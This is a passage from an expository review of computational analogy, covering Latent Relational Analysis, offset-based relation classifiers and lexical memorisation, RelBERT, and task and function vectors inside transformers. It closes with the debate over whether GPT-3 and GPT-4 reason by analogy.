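The relational similarity is the average of all the cosines that are at least as high as that of the two original pairs (0.525). Ten of the 16 qualify, and none of them involves pumping:volume. Their average is 0.677, compared with 0.428 for the runner-up, friction:heat, so the program correctly chooses mile:distance. When Turney averaged all 16 cosines instead of only the qualifying ones, accuracy on the SAT questions fell from 56% to 40%.

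The thesaurus ranks its words by closeness of meaning, but the program uses that ranking only to find substitutes for a word within its own pair, and never compares a quart with a mile.

### The SAT score and the pairs that never meet

Latent Relational Analysis answered 210 of the 374 questions correctly and 160 incorrectly, and skipped four. Its score of 56% is not significantly different from the 57% usually quoted for college-bound students. However, the human figure is an estimate, because it is the students' average on all the exam's verbal questions, not on these 374. Turney gives two reasons it may be inaccurate. His program scored 61% on the 190 questions from official tests and 51% on the rest, so his collection may be harder than the real exam. Analogies may also be somewhat harder than other verbal questions, in which case students would have scored below 57% on them.

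The program relied on many patterns for each word pair. When Turney kept only the strongest pattern in each vector, it scored 31%. With ten patterns it scored 45%, and it needed about 300 to come close to the full method. Its success did not come from picking words that often occur together, since always choosing the option whose words co-occur most gives 12% correct, which is worse than guessing.

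Turney also used the vectors to label pairs whose labels the program had not seen. He took 600 phrases such as "flu virus" and "laser printer", which people had sorted into 30 relations (a laser is the printer's instrument, for example). The program gave each phrase the label of the most similar phrase among the other 599. It was right 40% of the time, compared with 8% for always choosing the most common relation.

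The method is weakest on pairs whose words rarely occur together. In the four skipped questions, neither the question pair nor any of its substitutes appeared in a short phrase in the 50 billion words. Without the thesaurus, the number of skipped questions rose to 22 and the score fell to 49.5%. The older method with 64 fixed expressions skipped 34 questions on the same text, but only five with ten times as much text.

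More text therefore helps, but not with a pair of words that have never occurred together. If "quart" and "volume" had been such a pair, the program would have had to rely on "gallon" and "liter", inferring the relation for "quart" from its similarity to those words. For a new use far from the old ones, like most metaphors, there is no similar word to substitute. The method also has nothing to count for two senses of one word, since no phrase joins "chicken" the bird to "chicken" the meat.

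### Classifiers trained on offsets

Every word in a vocabulary has a vector, so a program can calculate the offset between two words even if they never appear together in a sentence. In *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read*, Vylomova, Rimell and colleagues (2015) tested whether a classifier can learn to recognise relations from these offsets. They collected 12,458 word pairs for 15 relations, including categories (animal:dog), parts (airplane:cockpit), past tenses (know:knew) and collective nouns (army:ants).

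They first trained a classifier to sort word pairs into nine of the relations and tested it on held-out pairs. Its average F-score was 0.97. The F-score combines precision, the share of accepted pairs that are correct, with recall, the share of correct pairs that the classifier accepts. But every test pair belonged to one of the nine relations, whereas most word pairs in a language have no relation of interest.

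The researchers then trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for each relation and added as many random pairs to the test as there were real ones. Precision for parts and wholes was only 0.13, so about seven out of eight accepted pairs were wrong. The past-tense classifier accepted turn:took. It had learned the two classes, a base-form verb first and a past tense second, but not the pairing, which requires both words to be forms of the same verb.

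### Why a classifier can ignore half of the pair

Earlier work had found a similar problem with categories. If the training pairs include cat:animal, dog:animal and pig:animal, the classifier can get them all right by learning that "animal" is a typical category word and accepting any pair that contains it. Levy, Remus, Biemann and Dagan (2015), in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*, named this *lexical memorisation*. *Relational Word Embeddings* (2019) gives the example of a model that accepts screen:animal as readily as dog:animal.

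With the simplest classifiers, this is not just a bad habit but a mathematical limit. A linear classifier on offsets gives the pair x:y the score

score(x, y) = w·(y − x) + b = w·y − w·x + b

where w and b are the numbers it learns. The score is a number that depends only on y, minus a number that depends only on x, plus a constant. Nothing in it measures how well the two words fit together. It follows that

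score(Berlin, Germany) + score(Moscow, Russia) = score(Moscow, Germany) + score(Berlin, Russia)

because both sides add up the same terms. Suppose the classifier accepts a pair when its score is positive, and it correctly accepts Berlin:Germany and Moscow:Russia. The sum is then positive, so at least one of the two wrong pairs must also have a positive score. The classifier will make Moscow the capital of Germany, or Berlin the capital of Russia, or both. Giving it the two vectors side by side instead of their difference does not help, because the score is still a sum of separate terms. A non-linear classifier can escape the limit, and Vylomova and colleagues used one in the test with random pairs. It still accepted turn:took, presumably because nothing in its training punished that mistake.

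*HyperLex* (2016) is a collection of word pairs that people rated, on a scale up to 10, for how far one thing is a type of the other. They rated plant:animal 0.13, but two regression models trained on other rated pairs predicted 6.95 and 7.39, because most of the training pairs containing "animal" had high ratings.

The usual way to detect memorisation is a *lexical split*, in which the training and test pairs have no words in common. Levy and colleagues found that scores fell under a lexical split, and the regression models in HyperLex also generalised poorly. *Hypernyms under Siege* (2016) reports that the split did not reduce scores dramatically on several datasets. But when the test included false pairs with switched categories, the best classifier's average precision over its top 100 pairs dropped from 0.995 to 0.575. The switched test is more revealing because a classifier can pass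 a lexical split without comparing the two words. If it has learned what general terms look like from words such as "animal", it can recognise "vehicle" as a general term without having seen it in training.

Shared vocabulary between training and test data is not always a flaw. *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016) argues that in practice, a program has usually seen both words of a new pair separately. Knowing that "animal" is often a category is then useful. This is a reasonable argument for filling gaps in a dictionary, but it helps less with the question of whether the relation itself carries over, because a program can score well just by knowing which words are often categories.

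### Teaching with wrong pairs

Vylomova and colleagues tried to make the classifier learn how the two words in a pair relate by adding two kinds of false pair to its training data. Reversed pairs (dog:animal for animal:dog) teach it the direction of the relation. Shuffled pairs, such as know:took, combine the first word of one pair with the second word of another from the same relation. Both words are still of the right type, so the classifier has to learn whether they belong together.

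| Relation | Example | Precision, true pairs only | Recall | Precision, with false pairs added | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part | airplane:cockpit | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Object and action | zip:coat | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Collective noun | army:ants | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| Past tense | know:knew | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Prefix "re-" | vote:revote | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.13 |

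Precision rose sharply where it had been poor, but the classifier became more conservative. For collective nouns, it still found herd:horses but missed run:salmon, party:jays and singular:boar. Vylomova and colleagues suspect this is because the words have multiple senses. "Run" and "party" seldom refer to groups of animals, so their vectors reflect other uses. The prefix "re-" had a similar problem, since "union" mostly occurs in texts about trade unions and "reunion" in texts about social gatherings.

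The false pairs also helped when the training and test words did not overlap. As the researchers added random pairs to this test, up to five times the number of real ones, the ordinary classifier's precision fell quickly. The classifier trained with false pairs kept nearly the same precision, but its recall was much lower. Offsets therefore support some transfer to pairs of unseen words, but the classifier that remains precise misses many of the real pairs.

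Bouraoui, Jameel and Schockaert (2017), in *Probabilistic Relation Induction in Vector Space Embeddings*, separated the two kinds of knowledge explicitly. Their model needs only a few example pairs and multiplies three factors:

score(s, t) = [f(s | right type) / f(s)] × [f(t | right type) / f(t)] × [f(t − s | related) / f(t − s | right types)]

Here f is a probability density, which the model estimates with bell curves fitted to the example words. For the relation between a capital and its country, the first factor is high if s resembles known capitals, and the second is high if t resembles known countries. The third compares the offset with those of correctly matched pairs and those of random capital–country combinations. Moscow:Germany does as well as Berlin:Germany on the first two factors, so only the third can separate them. If the relation has no consistent offset, the third factor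 is close to 1, and the model can only check that s resembles a capital and t a country. Fournier and colleagues' shuffling test suggests that this will happen often with facts about the world, where true and shuffled pairs have nearly parallel offsets.

The 2017 paper also proposes a version that drops the offset and learns a linear mapping from the first word to the second. This suits relations such as the one between wines and the foods that go with them. A wine's vector may reflect its sweetness and acidity, and a food's vector may reflect whether it is meat or fish. These properties can predict a good match even though no single offset leads from wines to foods.

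### Asking a language model about the pair

Language models such as Google's BERT (2018) learn by filling in blanks in sentences. They combine advantages of both approaches, since they are trained on many sentences that join two words but can also be given two words that never appeared together. *Inducing Relational Knowledge from BERT* (Bouraoui, Camacho-Collados and Schockaert, 2019) uses sentences from Wikipedia as templates. For capitals, the method collects sentences that mention Paris and France and replaces the two names with another pair, so it needs no existing sentence about the new pair. It then trains BERT to judge whether the result is a true example of the relation.

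Good templates are hard to find. "Paris is the capital of France" still works when Rome and Italy replace Paris and France, but "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris, France" does not. The program therefore hides one word of a pair at a time and keeps the sentences in which BERT fills the gap correctly for many of the example pairs. Filling gaps is still an unreliable way to decide whether a new pair is related. With "Macintosh" in place of the capital, one of BERT's top suggestions for the country was "Apple", because the two words are strongly associated even though the relation makes no sense. So the researchers trained a classifier on whole sentences, with reversed and recombined pairs as false examples.

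*RelBERT* (Ushio, Camacho-Collados and Schockaert, 2025; first circulated in 2023) turns this approach into a general method for producing a vector for any word pair. The paper explains the method's purpose with an SAT question that asks for the pair most like wing:air. A database of facts might record that wings are "used for" air, but that relation also fits lung:breath, engine:jet and flipper:water. A program needs a finer notion of the relation to choose the right answer, flipper:water.

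RelBERT starts from RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, and puts the two words into a fixed sentence, such as one that begins "Today, I finally discovered the relation between" and ends with a blank for the model to fill. The model produces a contextual embedding for each word or word fragment in the sentence. RelBERT averages these embeddings, leaving out the blank, to get the vector for the pair.

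Further training then adjusts the model so that pairs with the same relation get similar vectors. The examples come from SemEval-2012 Task 2, a dataset from a research competition, in which crowd workers rated how well word pairs exemplify 79 narrow relations. The relations fall into ten families, such as parts (building:wall), opposites (smooth:rough) and representation (groan:pain). For each narrow relation, Ushio and colleagues took the ten best-rated pairs as positive examples and the ten worst-rated as negative ones. For each family, the positive examples of the other families served as negatives. Training uses a contrastive loss. For a pair a, another pair p with the same relation and a set of pairs n with different relations, the model learns to reduce

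−log [ exp(cos(a, p)/τ) / ( exp(cos(a, p)/τ) + Σₙ exp(cos(a, n)/τ) ) ]

with τ = 0.5. Suppose there is one negative pair. If cos(a, p) is 0.8 and cos(a, n) is 0.2, the loss is 0.26. If both are 0.8, the loss rises to 0.69, and training pushes a and n apart.

To answer an analogy question, the program picks the option whose vector has the highest cosine with that of the question pair. Ushio and colleagues compared this with offsets of fastText vectors and with large language models that had no training on the task. The best of these on average was Flan-UL2, which chose the option that made "A is to B what C is to D" most probable. The figures for RelBERT are for its larger version:

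| Test | Chance | fastText offsets | Flan-UL2 | RelBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT questions | 20.0% | 47.1% | 50.0% | 73.3% |
| Google questions, multiple choice | 25.0% | 94.6% | 91.8% | 95.2% |
| BATS, multiple choice | 25.0% | 70.7% | 74.9% | 80.9% |
| T-REX (facts about named people, places and organisations) | 2.1% | 23.0% | 36.1% | 64.5% |
| SCAN (metaphors and scientific analogies) | 2.5% | 21.7% | 13.4% | 27.2% |

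On the SAT questions, RelBERT beat Latent Relational Analysis by 17 percentage points. But general models were already catching up. In the same study, GPT-4 scored 62.5% or 79.6%, depending on how the question was worded.

High scores on the Google questions don't show that a program can match a capital to its own country. For Paris:France, the wrong options are pairs like Rome:Oslo, Germany:Canada and Argentina:peso. None of them combines a capital with the wrong country, so a program that only recognises that a pair consists of a capital and a country will answer every such question correctly. The Berlin and Moscow example illustrates the same weakness, which also affects language models. Ushio and colleagues cite an earlier study in which such models classified both Paris:France and Rome:France as a capital and its country.

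In BATS, RelBERT's advantage over fastText offsets came from relations that a dictionary records, such as synonyms and categories, where it scored 72% against 34%. On facts about the world the two were nearly equal, at 71% and 72%. A vector made from a sentence about the word pair avoids the trouble that offsets have with synonyms.

SCAN is a harder and more informative test. One of its analogies compares the grounds of a building with the reasons for a theory, so that being solid corresponds to being rational. The wrong options are all the other word pairs from the same target domain, about 74 per question on average, so a program cannot find the answer by topic alone. On the metaphors, RelBERT scored 24.8%, fastText offsets 18.9% and guessing 2.4%. RelBERT's lead over offsets was six points, down from 26 on the SAT questions. So even a vector trained specifically on relations carries over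 only a little better than an offset when the two domains are far apart.

### Relations left out of the training

RelBERT's training data contains no word forms and no names of people or places, yet the model handled both. To test new relations more directly, Ushio and colleagues removed one relation family at a time from the data and trained the smaller version of RelBERT again. They then trained a small classifier on the resulting vectors to label pairs in standard collections. These are the F-scores for the missing relation:

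| Relation left out | Collection | Trained without it | Trained with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | CogALex-V | 60.5 | 68.2 |
| Opposites | EVALution | 72.0 | 73.6 |
| Categories | CogALex-V | 56.2 | 59.3 |
| Categories | EVALution | 58.5 | 57.5 |
| Parts | CogALex-V | 70.3 | 64.5 |
| Parts | EVALution | 64.5 | 68.8 |
| Synonyms | CogALex-V | 42.2 | 45.4 |
| Synonyms | EVALution | 37.5 | 41.0 |

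Most of the losses are small, and the score rose for the part-whole relation in CogALex-V. Ushio and colleagues conclude that RelBERT draws on knowledge of relations already in RoBERTa instead of generalising from the training pairs. In support of this, they report that a version trained on about 600,000 facts from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, correctly answered 22.7% of the questions made from ConceptNet. The version trained on the much smaller SemEval data correctly answered 39.8%.

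The test is limited evidence about new relations, because the small classifier was trained on labelled examples of the relation missing from RelBERT's training. The result shows that the vectors separate parts, for example, from other relations without RelBERT having been taught to do so, but not that the program could recognise parts without any examples. Individual score changes are also hard to interpret. In CogALex-V, the score for parts was also about 70 when the researchers removed opposites or synonyms instead, so differences of several points can arise for reasons unrelated to the missing relation.

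The T-REX results avoid the first problem because the program answered by cosine alone. RelBERT scored 64.5%, compared with 23.0% for offsets, which is probably the best evidence that a pair vector can represent kinds of relation it was not trained on. Training on familiar kinds of pair still helps, as the smaller version scored 83.6% on T-REX after training on other relations between named things, compared with 66.7% after training on SemEval.

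### Training on analogies and chaining relations

RelBERT learns from groups of pairs with the same relation, but a model can also learn from complete analogies. Petersen and van der Plas (2023), in *Can language models learn analogical reasoning?*, tried several ways of doing this, using questions closer to those that psychologists give to people than to the Google set. The models improved even with a little training data, and came close to human performance on a set of questions that people had also answered. Given these results, the poor scores of language models without such training in Ushio and colleagues' comparison may only mean that the models had not learned what the questions ask for.

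Other questions are hard because the two words are only indirectly related. "Umbrella" and "wet" are linked through rain, but a sentence that asks for the relation between them leaves the model to find this link itself. *Solving Hard Analogy Questions with Relation Embedding Chains* (Kumar and Schockaert, 2023) makes the link explicit by searching for intermediate words and representing the relation as a path, with a relation vector for each step. The method keeps the intermediate words for which these vectors are informative. For "umbrella" and "wet", one path would be the vector for umbrella:rain followed by the vector for rain:wet. These paths helped with hard analogy questions.

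Paths may also help with pairs that have several relations at once, such as mother:baby, an example from Peterson and colleagues. Like subtraction, RelBERT gives such a pair a single vector, while separate paths could match it with nurse:patient through care and with frog:tadpole through parenthood.

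## Relations inside large language models

RelBERT learned what makes two relations alike from word pairs that people had sorted by relation. A large language model can pick up a relation from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights (the numbers it learned in training), which researchers call *in-context learning*. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", it answers "Yellow", although the prompt does not name the relation. A four-term analogy is the same task with a single example pair.

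The answer alone does not show how the model produced it. The model might form a representation of the relation and apply it to "Corn", or it might compare "Corn" with each example in turn. In 2023, two groups tested the first possibility by extracting the representation from the model as it processed one prompt and inserting it as the model processed another.

Both groups studied transformers, the type of network behind nearly all large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, which it revises in a series of layers. The vector at a given layer is the token's *hidden state*. In each layer, several *attention heads* bring in information from earlier tokens, and a small network processes the token's own vector. Both add their output to the hidden state:

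hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + mₗ + Σⱼ aₗⱼ

Here hₗ is the hidden state after layer l, mₗ is the output of the small network, and aₗⱼ is the output of head j. The model predicts the next token from the last token's final-layer hidden state.

### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, looked for the relation in the hidden state of the last arrow in the prompt. That state could already contain information about the query word, "Corn", so they replaced "Corn" with an unrelated word, "Plum", and saved the arrow's hidden state from a middle layer as the *task vector*. Then they gave the model "Corn →" with no examples and overwrote the arrow's hidden state at the same layer with the task vector. The remaining layers had to produce the answer from "Corn" and the vector alone.

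"In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors" (Hendel et al., 2023) tests whether a vector extracted from a few examples of a task can replace those examples in the prompt. The experiments covered 18 simple tasks, such as translating a word, forming a plural or naming a capital, in seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. With the vector in place of the examples, the models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with the examples in view. With neither examples nor vector, they reached only 10–20%.

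In a further test, the researchers gave the model examples of one task and inserted the vector for another. The model mostly performed the inserted task, even though it still had access to the examples. When the examples turned verbs into the past tense and the vector was for "-ing" forms, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In two other conflicts, it performed the inserted task 77% and 78% of the time.

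These tasks were simple and had one-token answers. Hendel and colleagues also did not explain how the model builds the vector or how the later layers use it. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes that the vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt. If so, it would be loosely related to the averaged offset in 3CosAvg.

### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the relation to particular attention heads. For each task, they ran the model on 100 prompts with ten correct example pairs and averaged the output of every head at the last token. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that each word had a random partner, and ran the model again. During this second run, they replaced the output of one head with its average from the correct prompts and measured how much the probability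 of the right answer rose:

effect of a head = P(right answer | shuffled prompt, head replaced) − P(right answer | shuffled prompt)

In GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers of 16 heads each, the *function vector* for a task is the sum of the average outputs of the ten heads with the largest average effect across tasks. This vector was added to the hidden state of the last token about a third of the way through the network.

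The table gives average accuracy on six tasks: opposites, capital letters, capitals of countries, English to French, past tenses and plurals. The researchers counted only questions that the model answered correctly with ten proper examples, so 100% would mean the vector fully replaces the examples.

| Model | Shuffled examples | with function vector | No examples | with function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
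| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

In the first column of results, where the examples were shuffled into wrong pairs, the models still answered a third to a half of the questions correctly. They probably did this in much the same way as LRCos. Even wrong pairs such as France → Tokyo show that the answers are capitals, so the model only needs to find the capital most closely associated with the new country. A substantial part of a score on in-context analogies therefore does not depend on the pairing.

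The vector also works in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completed "The word x can be understood as a synonym for" with an opposite of x 2.4% of the time without the vector for opposites and 52.7% of the time with it, even though the correct completion is a synonym.

### Why a function vector is not an offset

Adding a vector to a hidden state resembles the parallelogram rule, but that rule fails for opposites. If an offset v turned every word into its opposite, then big + v = small and small + v = big. Adding the equations gives 2v = 0, so v would be zero and "big" would be its own opposite. Yet adding the function vector for opposites let GPT-J answer 48% of the questions correctly without examples. The later layers must therefore be transforming the word in response to the vector, rather than the vector shifting it by a fixed step.

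Two other results from Todd and colleagues support this reading. The vector has almost no effect in the last layers, where an offset should work as well as anywhere. The vector also contains more than a list of likely answers. Reading the vector for plurals as a prediction gives "cards", "stocks" and "helmets", so the researchers tested whether such words explain the effect by building substitute vectors that favoured the same 100 top words as the originals. For capitals, which form a class that a list of words can capture, the model answered 58% of the questions correctly with the substitute, against 83% with the original. For opposites, which don't form such a class, it answered 5% correctly with the substitute, against 48% with the original.

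The parallelogram does return one level up, between tasks. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", one task is to copy the first item (Italy), another is to name the capital of the first item (Rome), and a third is to copy the last item (France). The researchers calculated

capital of last = copy last + capital of first − copy first

and the resulting vector made GPT-J name the capital of the last country 60% of the time. Ten worked examples of the task itself gave only 32%. But the same sum reached only 7% for the opposite of the last word and 6% for its French translation, where worked examples gave 25% and 45%. Vector arithmetic on tasks, like that on words, is good for some relations and useless for others.

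Later researchers have varied Todd's method for building the vector. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extends it from example pairs to other kinds of prompt. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes another way of choosing the heads. For one task, only two of its ten heads were also chosen by Todd's method, yet its vector scored higher, at 0.37 against 0.27. The vector may therefore be more robust than the list of heads said to carry it.

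The test words in these experiments were absent from the examples, but the models had read them many times in training, very likely in the right pairing. Any model that can name the capital of the Netherlands has read that it is Amsterdam. The examples, or the vector, determine which of the things the model knows about a word it produces. This separates the relation from the word more cleanly than static embeddings do, but it is different from working out a relation for a word the model has never seen in that relation.

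### Decoding a relation with a matrix

If the later layers do something to the word, it might still be something simple. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether a single matrix could stand in for it. In "Miles Davis plays the", let s be the hidden state of the subject, Miles Davis, in a middle layer, and let o be the final hidden state from which the model predicts "trumpet". The researchers approximated the step from s to o for a given relation as

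o ≈ βWs + b

W is the model's Jacobian averaged over eight example subjects, so finding it required no training. The Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly. The vector b is the average of o − Ws. The factor β corrects for W's tendency to underestimate changes, and was 2.25 for GPT-J.

The parallelogram rule is the special case of this formula in which βW is the identity matrix, so that o ≈ s + b and b is the average offset. Other matrices can discard the parts of s unrelated to the relation. They can also represent opposites, because a matrix that flips one direction maps each word to its mirror image and the mirror image back to the word.

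The researchers tested 47 relations and measured *faithfulness*, meaning how often the matrix predicts the same first token as the full model for a new subject. In 48% of the relations, the matrix reproduced the model's answers for a majority of subjects. The offset version and a linear regression trained on the same number of examples did clearly worse. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method matched more than 6% of those answers. Failures were most common for relations whose answers are people or companies, and Hernandez and colleagues suggest there may be too many possible names to encode linearly in one layer.

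They also used the formula in reverse, calculating how the hidden state of Miles Davis would have to change for the matrix to produce "guitar". They then made that change and let the model continue. For the relations they compared in detail, this worked about as well as substituting the hidden state of Cat Stevens, who plays the guitar. The linear description is therefore more than a correlation, at least for the relations it fits.

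In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) found that linear decoding also fits some relations much better than others in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B. Faithfulness was 87.5% for countries and their capitals but 7.5% for people and their fathers. They could predict much of this variation without using the relation. They placed each subject in the neutral phrase "... is known for", decoded the words the model was ready to produce from the subject's hidden state, and checked how high the relation's answer ranked. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated with faithfulness at 0.74. When writing freely, the model mentioned the country 96% of the time for cities and the father 11% of the time for people.

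On this evidence, a matrix works when the subject's hidden state already contains the answer prominently, and the matrix mostly picks it out. Rohweder and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Merullo and colleagues, in which the linear fit was better when subject and object often occurred together in the training text. This suggests that the matrices may work poorly on unseen pairs, whereas static offsets held up when researchers deleted the co-occurrences of "king" and "queen".

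Some of the faithfulness scores are also too high, because they count only the first token of the answer. For the relation between a person and their university, OLMo's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a matrix that always produces "University" would get all 54 right.

### Matching offsets after removing the rest

The offset version may have failed partly because hidden states contain much besides meaning. For "boat", this includes the spelling, the part of speech and the rhyme with "coat", all of which affect the distances between vectors. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) tested whether the offsets match after the irrelevant information is removed.

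A small example shows how much difference this can make. Let the first coordinate stand for the country, the second for whether the word is a city, and the third for something about its spelling:

| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| Athens | (1, 1, 4) |
| Greece | (1, 0, 0) |
| China | (2, 0, 1) |
| Beijing | (2, 1, 0) |

Athens − Greece + China gives (2, 1, 5). The nearest word is Athens, at a distance of 1.4, while Beijing is 5 away. Without the spelling coordinate, the result is (2, 1), which matches Beijing exactly, so the offsets for meaning are the same and the distance to Beijing comes entirely from spelling.

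In a real model, meaning and spelling do not have separate coordinates, so the researchers needed another way to separate them. They used two kinds of attention head that Feucht and colleagues had identified in earlier work on how models copy text. *Token induction heads* copy the exact tokens of an earlier passage, and *concept induction heads* copy the meanings of words. Each head has two weight matrices, V and O, and their product OV determines what the head reads from a hidden state and passes on. Adding up these products for the 80 strongest concept heads gives a single matrix, the *concept lens*:

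L = Σ OV, summed over the 80 heads

The *token lens* is the same sum for the 80 strongest token heads. The researchers took the hidden states of four words in Llama-2-7b, multiplied each by L, and checked whether

L·Athens − L·Greece + L·China

was nearest to L·Beijing. For comparison, they also used the raw hidden states and a lens made from all the attention heads in the model. Accuracy was 47% with raw hidden states and 80% with the concept lens.

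The gain depended on the type of relation. Feucht and colleagues used the 14 relations of the Google test and put the same short phrase before every word in a relation, so that the model would read it in the right sense:

| Relation | Example | Phrase before each word | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country and capital | Greece:Athens | She travelled to | Concept lens best, and as accurate as the model itself with five examples |
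| Family words | uncle:aunt | Did you talk to her | Concept lens best |
| Plural nouns | cow:cows | Here is a random word in English: | Both lenses work |
| Plural verbs | search:searches | Here is a random word in English: | Only the token lens works |
| Present participles | code:coding | Here is a random word in English: | Token lens best, but less accurate than expected for such a simple relation |
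| Adverbs, comparatives, superlatives | big:bigger | Here is a random word in English: | Neither lens beats the lens made from all heads |
| Opposites | likely:unlikely | Here is a random word in English: | No lens should work, for the reason given above |

Inflections differ in how much they change a word's meaning. The plural "cows" differs from "cow" in both meaning (more than one cow) and spelling. The verb "searches" differs from "search" mainly in agreeing with its subject, which has little to do with the verb's meaning.

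The phrases matter because some words are ambiguous. Accuracy on currencies was much lower without "You will have to pay in", probably in part because the model does not treat "real" as Brazilian money when the word appears alone. Here a few words of context are enough to select one sense, whereas a static vector is the same in every context.

The researchers also tried 27 relations from the function-vector study, and many failed. In some, such as a word and its first letter, many words share one answer, so the pairs cannot form parallelograms. Others, such as a national park and its state, may be too complex for the hidden state of a single word to record directly. Keeping only 256 of the lens's 4,096 dimensions did not reduce accuracy on the relations where this was tried.

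This test is stricter than the tests of static embeddings in one respect, because the words in the question remained possible answers, and the wrong answers were often question words. Linzen's program almost never succeeded under that condition. The test is also easier in one respect, because the program chose among the words in the relation's own list instead of a whole vocabulary. For capitals, the list still contained all the other capitals, so knowing that the answer is a capital was not enough.

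Liu and colleagues trained their transformation of GloVe on analogies, but Feucht and colleagues built their lens without any. The heads copy meanings as part of the model's ordinary processing, and the parallelograms are a by-product. This is good evidence that regular relations between words arise in the model without anyone putting them there. However, it comes from one model and from word lists that had been public for twelve years, so it does not establish that a new word would end up in the right place.

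### Did GPT-3 reason by analogy?

Some researchers examined the models' internal workings, while others debated their answers. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) compared people with GPT-3, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, on four kinds of problem: grids of digits with one missing entry, letter strings, four-term word analogies and stories.

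The word analogies came from four existing collections with available human results, including Turney's SAT questions. The researchers added each answer option to the question and took the one to which GPT-3 gave the highest average log probability. GPT-3 did as well as people or better on three collections, and slightly worse on the fourth but still within the human range. On the fourth collection, both people and GPT-3 did worse when the first pair was far in meaning from the second. GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were about three times higher for the near analogies, but this estimate is rough, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 8.5.

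These scores have two weaknesses as evidence that GPT-3 carried relations over. First, scoring by probability favours an option that often follows C in ordinary text, whatever A and B are. Linzen's check of leaving out A and B would help here too. Second, GPT-3 could have recalled answers, since all four collections had appeared in earlier research and its training data could have included the questions, the answers or both. Webb and colleagues could guarantee novelty only for the digit grids, which they had invented for the study.

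Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replied with altered versions of the problems. They argued that a solver who understands the abstract pattern should do just as well after a change that leaves the pattern intact. In a letter-string problem, the solver sees "a b c d" become "a b c e" and must change "i j k l" in the same way. Lewis and Mitchell shuffled some letters of the alphabet, or replaced the alphabet with a sequence of symbols, and showed the new order with each problem. On the simplest problems, people were correct 75% of the time across all alphabets, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. People were about as accurate with the altered alphabets as with the normal one, while the models' accuracy fell sharply. On harder problems, both people and models did badly.

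The other alterations gave mixed results:

| Problem | Change | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit grids | Missing entry moved from the corner | 72% → 77% | 81% → 48% |
| Digit grids | Symbols instead of digits | 72% → 70% | 81% → 79% |
| Stories | Right answer listed second instead of first | 78% → 78% | 100% → 72% |
| Stories | Right answer reworded | 78% → 70% | 86% → 72% |

The story problems came from the set by Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus that includes Karla the hawk. There are only 18 of them, so the drop after rewording could be chance. In the original wording, the correct answers also tended to follow the first story sentence by sentence, which gave both people and models a shortcut.

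None of these changes affects a word analogy. The letter strings and digit grids contain no word meanings, and the stories test whole plots. Lewis and Mitchell left out the four-term analogies because they thought language models solve these easily, probably thanks to their learned word embeddings. This explanation assumes a lot, since static offsets do poorly once the program may return a word from the question. Lewis and Mitchell also left out the one type of letter problem that involved words. In it, "a b c" becomes "a b d", and the solver has to change "cold cool warm" in the same way, to "cold cool hot". GPT-3 had done well on these problems, but all of them used the same five sequences, such as "penny nickel dime quarter".

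Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, answered that a shuffled alphabet tests counting, since the solver has to find each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and language models were known to count badly. They tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code, which it used to look up positions. It did about as well as people, while GPT-4 without code did significantly worse. Lewis and Mitchell rejected this defence because a person can solve the problems by seeing which letter comes next, without knowing that b is the sixth letter. They are right about people, but this does not settle what the models' failure means. GPT-4 could name the next letter in a shuffled alphabet nearly every time, so it understood the alphabet but failed to use it in the analogy. That looks like a weakness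 in combining steps, and is little evidence of whether GPT-4 had a notion of succession.

### Children, association and recall

In *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024), Claire Stevenson and her colleagues gave letter-string analogies and altered versions of them to children, adults and several models. The models did poorly on the altered versions compared with people. Another study by the same group, *Do large language models solve verbal analogies like children do?*, tested word relations. It examined whether models reach the right answer by association with the third word, as young children tend to do. For dog:puppy::cow:?, a child who goes by association may say "milk", while a child who uses the relation says "calf". When the strongest associate of the third word is the right answer, both approaches succeed. The researchers concluded that the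 models also often solved analogies by association.

The scores in this dispute are for models from 2022 to 2024 and don't show what current models can do. Most of the newer models that Liu and colleagues tested, for instance, scored slightly higher than the average human answer. Test design is still a concern, because a stronger model has usually also been trained on more of the published tests.

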